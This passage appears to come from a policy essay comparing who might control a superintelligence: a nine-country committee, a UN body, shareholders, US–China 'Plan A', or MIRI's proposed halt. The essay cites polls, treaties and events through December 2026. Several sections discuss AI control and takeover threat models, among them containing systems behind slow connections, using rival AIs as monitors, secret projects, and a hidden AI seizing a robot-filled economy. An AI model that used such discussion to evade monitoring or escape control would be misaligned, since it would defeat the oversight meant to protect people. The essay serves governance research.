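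Readers might suspect that Rost rigged the tests against any powerful AI, since they come from democratic theory. Rost replies that existing institutions get mixed results, with central banks doing well on accountability and emergency powers doing badly on corrigibility. This shows that the tests can distinguish between human institutions, but not that a superintelligence could ever pass them. Rost also leaves open whether a theory that gave up public reasons and popular control could still be democratic.

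Human control would avoid some of these failures, because voters can question and replace their delegates. But if the delegates approved whatever the system recommended and couldn't explain why, voters would be no better off than if the system governed openly.

### The countries left out

About nine in ten people live outside the nine founding countries, which is the weakest point in the committee's claim to legitimacy. MacAskill and Hadshar defend the exclusion in their Forethought note on world government. They doubt that the United States would give up enough power for a global democracy and worry that pushing for one could end with the country building AGI alone. They also think that including everyone would add little moral diversity.

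Their most controversial argument is that a global democracy might be more authoritarian. They cite a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of respondents approved of government by a strong leader or the armed forces, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join an AGI project.

*Thoughts on AGI and world government* does not name the survey it uses, but the countries it lists closely match those in Pew Research Center's *Who likes authoritarianism, and how do they want to change their government?* (2024). Pew surveyed about 31,000 adults in early 2023. The share who approved of either military rule or a leader who could ignore parliament and the courts ranged from 8% in Sweden to 85% in India, with a median of 31% across countries.

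The 64% is therefore probably a share of people rather than countries. India and Indonesia, where 77% approved, have about half the population of the 24 countries. So the survey is a reason to worry about a world body that allocates votes by population, but a weaker objection to one vote per country, because the median country in the survey was no more authoritarian than the likely members. However, Pew's sample included few poor countries, and approval tended to be higher in middle-income countries than in rich ones.

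Approving of a strong leader is also different from demanding one. When Pew asked people how to improve their democracy, Greece, Israel and Spain were the only countries where as many as 1% suggested replacing it with something undemocratic. Some people in the committee's likely member countries also approve of undemocratic systems. In the United States, which would have most of the committee's votes, 38% of adults under 30 approved of at least one of the two systems.

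MacAskill and Hadshar would have a better argument if they looked at governments instead of citizens, since a world body would seat dictators whatever their people thought. In a footnote, they suppose that a democratic leader has a 20% chance of having authoritarian impulses. If four democratic leaders had to collude to turn the project into an autocracy, the chance that all four had such impulses would be 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. If two of the four were already dictators, the chance would rise to 0.2², or 4%. But if admitting two dictators also raised the number who had to collude to six, it would still be 0.16%. Dictators are therefore a danger mainly when they can replace democratic leaders in the group that has to collude.

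### The case for a United Nations body

A body open to every state would let countries help make the rules they have to live under. Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, says multilateral diplomacy differs from a "coalition of the willing" because it is inclusive and its general principles apply to all members alike. AI governance has rarely worked this way. Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect?*, cites a 2024 UN count of membership in the seven most important international AI initiatives. The G7 countries belonged to all of them, and about a hundred states belonged to none.

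MacAskill grants that a UN project would be more legitimate and more likely to include China, but governments might not build one. Chesterman, principal researcher for the UN body that made the count, recalls that when states discussed AI at the UN's Summit of the Future in 2024, there was "no appetite and even less money" for an ambitious institution. He thinks major changes in world order usually require a crisis, as the League of Nations and the UN each required a world war. Waiting for one would be risky, because the crisis might be the loss of control that the institution was supposed to prevent.

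A UN body would have faults of its own. If each country had one vote, about a hundred small states would each have at least 100 times as much voting power per person as the United States, according to MacAskill and Hadshar. A dictator's delegate would also give the consent of a government but not of its people.

The coalition could meet part of the objection without handing over the whole project. It could build and run the system but be required to get approval from most of the world's states for the few decisions that threaten outsiders most, such as using force against a non-member or claiming resources in space. The United States might refuse even this, though it would give up much less than under a global democracy, and outsiders would have some real control over those decisions.

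### Whether shares can stand in for votes

In 2025, the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed another way to include outsiders, which he called the Open Global Investment model. Private companies would build AGI under the regulation of their home government, and people, funds and governments anywhere could buy shares. The model needs no treaty and little public money, and companies are less likely to resist it than nationalisation. Bostrom sees it as a double veto, because a step needs the support of both the company and its host government, while a state-run project needs only the government's.

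Shares would spread the profits of AGI more widely than closed ownership would, and governments could tax the largest fortunes to spread the profits further. But shares are a much weaker way to represent people. Suppose a company is worth $2 trillion and every share carries one vote. A hundred million people who each invested $1,000 would together hold 5% of the votes, and people with no savings would have none. A state investment fund controlled by one ruler could also buy 5% for $100 billion.

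Even large investors might have little influence, because founders at several leading AI companies hold special shares with extra votes. The companies would have to give these up before open investment could become shared control. MacAskill and Hadshar add that corporate governance was not designed to handle political power and has not been tested for it. Foreign shareholders would also depend on the host government, which could change the rules after they invested.

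The model also has a fairness problem, because it would make founders and early investors immensely rich, including people whose work may have made a catastrophe more likely. Bostrom answers that they invested under the existing rules and that there should be a presumption against confiscating their gains later. That is a reasonable defence of their property, but it does not give them a right to govern. Shares could work better as a supplement to votes, as in MacAskill's plan, where private investors receive profits and governments make the decisions.

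### Whom Americans say they would trust

Surveys can show whether an arrangement would begin with much consent, though they cannot confer legitimacy. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reports a RAND survey of 2,000 American adults from March and April 2025. Respondents were asked whom they would trust most "to manage and operate" AI systems as the systems become more capable. The most common answer was "none of the above". Among those who chose an option, more than half picked a multinational partnership or a public-private one, ahead of private firms or the US government alone.

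Sargent and colleagues treat "none of the above" as having no opinion, but it could equally mean distrust of every option. Among respondents, 72% rated the importance of the United States leading the world in AI at six or more out of ten.

Later in 2025, two larger or more specific surveys put experts first. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) asked 2,000 American adults who should decide whether and how to develop superhuman AI. The top three choices were international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations; technology companies came fourth. In the same poll, 65% thought the concentration of power in whoever creates the technology was a good reason not to develop it.

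Anthropic (2026) published a YouGov survey of 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over, conducted in November and December 2025. Asked whom they trusted to decide how AI is developed and used, 43% said they trusted independent experts, 20% the federal government, 20% international bodies, 19% state and local government, and 15% AI companies. Anthropic, as an AI company, has no obvious reason to exaggerate distrust of AI companies. But the question was about AI in general, and people might answer differently about a system that could rule the world.

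Neither a committee of governments nor a single company is the public's favourite. A committee could respond by letting independent scientists block a deployment, although voters elect neither scientists nor executives.

Support for international control also depends heavily on how the question is worded. Gallup found that most Americans favour multilateral cooperation in developing AI. But Fathom's *AI Governance* reports that while 83% supported slowing AGI until people understand the risks better, they split almost evenly on international coordination to manage the slowdown. Support fell further when the question said that the United States would give up some control over its own AI decisions, which any real committee would require.

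Many people might prefer that nobody build a superintelligence yet. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, which published the Bryson Gillette poll, launched a statement calling for a ban until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that superintelligence will be safe. In a poll for *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, 69% agreed with a similar condition and 9% disagreed. Both groups were campaigning for restrictions. The poll question also combined safety with public support, so the result doesn't show how much people value being consulted.

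All these polls are of Americans, who would be the best-represented people on the committee, so the results are not evidence of whether people in the excluded countries would accept it.

### Whether legitimacy would change the results

An arrangement that people accept may also work better. Sargent and colleagues cite research linking trust in institutions to compliance with rules about new technology. An AGI project would need engineers to join it, towns to accept its data centres and foreign governments to admit its inspectors. If these groups thought the project had no right to the power it was building, some would refuse or quietly cheat.

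MacAskill and Hadshar warn that the prospect of a world government might drive excluded states to steal the model weights, cut corners on safety to catch up, or attack the project with missiles. A state that expects to share the benefits and keep its independence has less reason to take such risks. Admitting more states to the project would leave fewer outsiders with a motive for sabotage but create more opportunities for leaks.

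These practical advantages would probably shrink as the system improved, as would the other founders' leverage over the host. Excluded countries therefore have the most bargaining power before AGI exists, while the project still depends on their minerals, markets and restraint. They would do better to use it to secure enforceable rights, such as kill switches or a vote on the use of force, than to accept a promise of future income.

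## How the choice of controller changes the risk of misalignment

A legitimate committee could still build a superintelligence that escapes its control. The choice of controller affects this risk because it helps determine how long developers can test a system before a rival overtakes them. A joint project with no close rival can slow down without being overtaken. But a bureaucratic one might waste its lead or blunder, and the countries it left out might act recklessly.

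### Racing, monopoly and delay

Rendall and colleagues warn that a race between the United States and China could lead to war before either country had a superintelligence. Governments can't count AI capabilities the way they count missiles, so both might enter a war expecting to win. A government might also attack first if it believed, even mistakenly, that its rival was about to neutralise its nuclear weapons. A race also encourages both sides to cut back on safety, which raises the risk of misalignment whoever wins. Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet seem determined to race to superintelligence, so an American attempt to get there first could push China into competing.

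Caution already puts companies at a competitive disadvantage. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026 to work on safety. Two months later, it said the pause had done real harm to its competitive position and complained that it increasingly makes important safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards. Having paused, OpenAI has an obvious interest in rules that slow its competitors, but the complaint is plausible.

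How long a project can pause before a rival catches up depends on which countries belong to it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both paused but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, the next country would probably catch up within a couple of years.

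MacAskill's proposed Intelsat for AGI would leave China out at first, so its lead over China would be about the same as America's unless its members used their control of the chip supply to slow China. The coalition would end the race among American companies, but a purely American project could do that too. Much of the extra safety would therefore come from controlling chips or including China, and little from the number of governments on the board.

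Suppose the risk of misalignment starts at 40% and each month of testing removes a tenth of what remains. Six months of testing would reduce the risk to 21%, and two years would reduce it to 3%. If meetings and paperwork used up half of the time, the figures would be 29% and 11%. With these invented numbers, a slow US–China project (11%) is safer than an efficient American one (21%), but a slow coalition of allies (29%) is more dangerous than either.

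Countries outside the committee could shorten the lead further by stealing the weights, as MacAskill and Hadshar fear. A country that did this would be in a hurry and might know little about how to keep the system safe. The committee would have restarted the race it was supposed to end. But a single controller could provoke the same reactions, since other countries have at least as much reason to fear one American president as they do nine governments. The terms a project offers outsiders may matter more than how many governments run it.

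### How much extra risk is worth accepting

Someone who prefers a committee's rule to a single controller's might accept a somewhat higher risk of misalignment to get it. Let *p* be the chance of misalignment under a single controller and *d* the risk that a committee would add. Let *c*, *s* and *m* be the values of the committee, single-controller and misaligned outcomes, on a scale where the best feasible future scores 1. The expected values are

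single controller: (1 − *p*)*s* + *pm*

committee: (1 − *p* − *d*)*c* + (*p* + *d*)*m*

If *c* is greater than *m*, the committee is the better aim whenever

*d* < (1 − *p*)(*c* − *s*) / (*c* − *m*).

The numerator is the gain from the committee's better governance, which counts only if the system is aligned. The denominator is the loss each time a committee that would have succeeded ends up with a misaligned system instead.

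With *p* = 0.2, *c* = 0.8, *s* = 0.5 and *m* = 0.1, the limit is 0.8 × 0.3 / 0.7, or about 34 percentage points. The committee would be the better aim even if its risk of misalignment were 50% and the single controller's were 20%. But the limit falls quickly as the single controller's outcome improves.

| Value of single-controller outcome (*s*) | Limit on added risk | Highest acceptable risk under a committee |
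|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 34 points | 54% |
| 0.6 | 23 points | 43% |
| 0.7 | 11 points | 31% |
| 0.8 | 0 | 20% |
| 0.9 | −11 points | 9% |
| 1.0 | −23 points | None |

If *s* exceeds *c*, the committee is worth aiming for only if it is safer than the single controller. At *s* = 0.9, it must reduce the risk of misalignment from 20% to below 9%. If *s* is above 0.975, the single controller is the better choice even if the committee would never produce a misaligned system.

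Herd's estimates put *s* close to *c*. He gives a secure ruler a 90–99% chance of a good outcome. If a good outcome under a ruler is worth 0.8, the same as the committee's, and a bad one is worth nothing, *s* is between 0.72 and 0.79, and the limit is between one and nine points. On those assumptions, a little bureaucratic incompetence would make the committee the worse choice. If a bad outcome is instead worth −1, because a cruel ruler is worse than an empty universe, a 10% chance of it lowers *s* to 0.62 and raises the limit to about 21 points.

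Davidson's view has the opposite effect. If a misaligned system is no worse than a human dictator, so that *m* and *s* are both 0.5, the limit is 80 points. Because the single controller already has a 20% risk of misalignment, the committee's risk would have to exceed 100% to make it the worse choice.

The possibility of capture lowers *c*. If there is a 50% chance that one person will capture the committee, and the outcome would then be worth 0.5, the committee's average value falls from 0.8 to 0.65 and the limit falls from 34 points to 22.

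The formula compares two projects that already exist. It therefore leaves out the risk that pushing for a committee leads to a more concentrated project instead, which MacAskill and Hadshar concede could happen.

People also disagree widely about *p*. If it is 10%, the limit is 39 points, but if it is 90%, the limit is only four, because the quality of government would rarely affect the outcome. At 90%, replacing the single controller with an equally risky committee would raise the expected value from 0.14 to 0.17. Keeping the single controller but reducing the risk to 20% would raise it to 0.42. So it makes sense for people who expect misalignment to prioritize delay over the choice of controller.

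### AI 2040: Plan A

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind *AI 2027*, published a plan of this kind called *AI 2040*. The plan is a recommendation, not a prediction. In its scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040, though companies would otherwise have built it in 2030.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who wrote parts of the scenario, explains how the two governments could do this without trusting each other. They would first take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, which is feasible because only a few companies design them and a few factories make them. They would then trace existing chips through sales records and large data centres' electricity use, and move them to licensed data centres where each country's inspectors could check what the other is doing. The monitoring technology would take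 a year or two to develop. China might agree because it is losing the race and would gain from an enforced tie.

The AI Futures Project expects the two countries to find about 98.5% of existing chips. It calculates that a secret project using the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion and a decisive strategic advantage. This is one reason the plan does not recommend waiting fifty years. Better chips and algorithms would also eventually let someone train a dangerous system on equipment small enough to hide.

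The deal might also collapse. The New START treaty, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, broke down over Ukraine and expired in 2026. If an AI deal had a 5% chance of collapsing each year, the chance of collapse would be 40% within ten years and 92% within fifty. The 5% figure is invented, but it illustrates why the plan is to finish the work while the deal lasts.

In the early 2030s, companies resume training under a limit on capability, which both countries raise at the same rate. They stop in the mid-2030s, when their systems are about as capable as the best human experts. Engineers don't assume these systems are aligned, so they keep them in data centres with connections so slow that copying the weights out would take decades, and use AIs from other companies and countries to watch them. These measures would not contain a superintelligence, so the plan forbids building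 one at this stage. Meanwhile, billions of copies of the systems work on alignment.

### How Plan A spreads power, and who has it in 2040

Because Plan A keeps rival companies instead of one joint project, no president or chief executive could take control of the whole effort. Everyone in the world could use the companies' systems. In Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence*, Kokotajlo said the companies should be open about "everything but the model weights" so that outsiders can check their work.

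The United States and China would still have most of the political power. Other countries would follow the rules in return for data centres on their territory and a share of the wealth, but would have hardly any vote. The two superpowers would in effect form a committee that decides how capable AI may become, without giving joint orders to one system.

Economic growth could also upset the balance between them. Rodriguez and Cox note that the economy would still roughly double every year. If the American and Chinese economies started out equal, and America's grew by 150% a year while China's grew by 100%, America's would be about nine times as large after ten years. The plan therefore confines the fastest growth to special zones that all parties can monitor.

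In the scenario, people give AIs what Astral Codex Ten calls the "sovereignty layer" of government around 2040, once they are very confident that the AIs are aligned. Presidents and party leaders still make ordinary policy, but an AI controls the nuclear missiles, for example, and refuses to launch them for someone attempting a coup. Each country might give its AIs its own values or let companies and individuals choose, and the AIs would bargain over conflicts. They start an intelligence explosion soon after the handover, though they could wait until 2100 if they thought they needed the time.

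Human governments advise and make policy, while value-aligned systems decide whether anyone may use force against them, so neither a committee of governments nor a single person has the final say over the superintelligence. This would protect people from a dictator as long as the alignment work had succeeded, but if it had failed, the handover would give the weapons to misaligned systems.

A commenter on LessWrong asked how the AIs would become good enough at philosophy to settle questions such as what counts as torture. A member of the AI Futures Project agreed that this might be very difficult and might not happen by default, and wished the team had thought about it more carefully. The scenario relies largely on many people having years to work on the problem with AIs of roughly human ability.

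Some people reject any handover. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in November 2026 that "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI", according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. He was writing about the industry's direction, not Plan A, but Plan A ends with the kind of handover he opposes.

### Whether Plan A could hold progress back

The most persistent critic on LessWrong thought Plan A focused too much on large data centres, because researchers could still publish ideas that might make a superintelligence possible on modest hardware. The critic wanted criminal penalties for spreading advanced AI knowledge. The AI Futures Project replied that the plan does try to slow progress in algorithms, and that restricting speech would make it harder for the public to judge the risks.

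Lukas Finnveden pointed out that secrecy might also make the deal unstable. If only the American and Chinese governments knew an extremely efficient algorithm, each could run it without the other noticing. But publishing the algorithm would also be dangerous, because anyone could then try it.

Another critic doubted that regulators could tell safe research from dangerous research. He imagined an Indian company publishing a method that makes its AI more pleasant to use and perhaps also smarter. The American regulator has 200 staff and many complaints to handle about issues such as bias. By the time it investigates, several other companies have copied the method, and the president is busy with a war. He guessed that this kind of regulation would slow progress by a factor of two at most, and that countries willing to bend the rules would benefit most.

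This seems to me a serious objection, because small improvements in algorithms are hard to recognise and easy to deny, whereas inspectors can count chips and factories. The same critic suggested destroying many existing chips, the factories and their machines. Rebuilding the industry might take ten to twenty years, so the race could not restart at once if the deal collapsed.

Kokotajlo thought this could be as good as Plan A or better. But a secret project with 100,000 chips would have a larger advantage in a world where everyone else had given up their chips. The critic answered that chips wear out in about five years and that spies would probably find the project. He also argued that a secret AI would be more dangerous under Plan A, because it could take over an economy already full of robots and computers.

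Another objection was that both countries had a reason to cheat, because each would gain power by secretly building a more capable system than the deal allowed. Fear of misalignment would lower the limit they agreed on but would not remove the reason to break it. Inspections could remove that reason if they made cheating likely to fail. One reader added that countries sometimes keep promises even when breaking them would benefit them.

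Delay also has a downside if AI is less dangerous than its critics think. A reader of Astral Codex Ten objected that slowing progress would postpone useful inventions for no reason if no intelligence explosion was coming. Another wanted more attention to a world where AI's ability to improve itself stalls. People in that world could still lose power gradually, or to a small group that controls ordinary AI.

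### MIRI's agreement to halt development

MIRI's draft agreement, published in November 2025, would halt AI progress earlier than Plan A would, before anyone built an AGI able to automate AI research. The halt would last until people could build a superintelligence safely, which Scher and colleagues expect could take decades.

The United States and China would lead the coalition and be the first members of its executive council, which could later admit other powerful states. The agreement would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a quarter of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its R1 model. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, while smaller ones would need neither. People could keep using existing models.

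To enforce these limits, governments would locate AI chips and let inspectors into the buildings that house them. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept in a monitored building. The agreement would also ban research that made AI significantly more capable or made the rules impossible to enforce. Without this ban, developers could use better algorithms to build dangerous systems with training runs below the limit.

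Scher and colleagues acknowledge several drawbacks of the agreement. People would lose the benefits of more capable AI, the United States would give up its lead, and inspections could leak secrets. The agreement could also help authoritarian governments, though they think the present course is worse in this respect. A state with the power to inspect computers and forbid research could use that power against its critics.

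MIRI argues that the danger is large enough to justify these drawbacks. Many experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction at about 10%, and societies strictly regulate far smaller risks, such as those from nuclear power. MIRI itself thinks the risk is much higher. But a reader who accepts only the 10% figure might still prefer Plan A, since it offers more of AI's benefits and also tries to reduce the risk.

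A long halt is more vulnerable to political collapse than a ten-year slowdown. Astral Codex Ten also argues that delay leaves other dangers, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics, which AI might help to prevent. If little useful alignment work happened during the halt, its collapse would leave the world with much the same risk of misalignment as before.

Supporters of a long halt think the world would probably use the time well. One LessWrong commenter hoped that in a century the great powers might be as friendly as France and Germany are now. Another wanted to use the time to raise human intelligence, so that wiser people could decide what to build. Kokotajlo replied that raising everyone's intelligence substantially would take at least forty years, and that smarter people might just race faster. His team still includes an indefinite halt among its alternatives. Timewell, a company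 blog, lists it as Plan S, and Kokotajlo said it might even be better than Plan A.

A halt would postpone the choice of controller and give the two governments longer to negotiate. They would still have to decide when to lift the halt, who could then build a superintelligence, and whose orders it would follow.

### What governments have agreed by December 2026

In September 2026, the United States and China announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for warning each other about serious incidents, but they have not agreed to slow AI development. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements. The White House calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", but the Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, so the name does not mean that the two countries are negotiating over who would control a superintelligence.

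Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said on 10 November that he expected the dialogue to include ways of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Xi also told Trump that the two countries should keep AI under human control, according to Chinese state media quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

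An agreement about military decisions is useful, but it would not stop either country from training a more capable system. Plan A would also need joint control of chips, and American policy is moving the other way. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips in the same week as the meeting. Bessent said American laboratories needed to keep their lead, and a government that thinks it is ahead will find enforced parity much less attractive.

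Trump told the other leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, as The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reports. He and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

The main step in the United States has been a voluntary accord that Trump and leading technology executives signed at the White House in September. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* describes it as mainly self-regulation. The accord may improve the companies' internal controls, but a company that fears losing the race can still ignore it.

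The United Nations has only called for negotiations. At a summit in Barbados, Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to create a framework by next year for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. He said the aim was not to stop innovation. dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* reports that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders have signed a separate Paris Call for AI Security. French President Emmanuel Macron wants companies to accept the call's principles before they can sell in participating markets. That would put pressure on companies if enough large markets took part.

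Some individuals want much more, but their demands are not government policy. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) called on governments to act before another warning. When several heads of state jointly called for control of the most advanced models, Brakel (2026) responded in *We must pressure AI companies* that companies should immediately limit the use of AI to improve itself. In late November, after Wang's warning about losing control, the American congresswoman Yassamin Ansari called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence.

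On 30 November OpenAI proposed that developers limit how far a superintelligence may surpass people, and show that they have enough safeguards before passing each new level of capability. The limits could rise as safeguards and human abilities improve. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) traces the proposal to an essay that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published eight days earlier.

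OpenAI suggests measuring capability partly by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. Lower scores are better, and a model that gives the correct next word a 25% chance every time has a perplexity of four. Companies would have to test their models on the same text for a fair comparison. People still couldn't tell from a low score whether a model would obey its makers, so OpenAI wants the first threshold to depend on whether people can monitor the model reliably.

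The proposal has no numerical limit and no means of enforcement, though it addresses the disadvantage of pausing alone. OpenAI says it would "rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future, and that no company should emerge as the only winner. But it does not specify which people should have control, and a system that obeyed one president would still be under human control.
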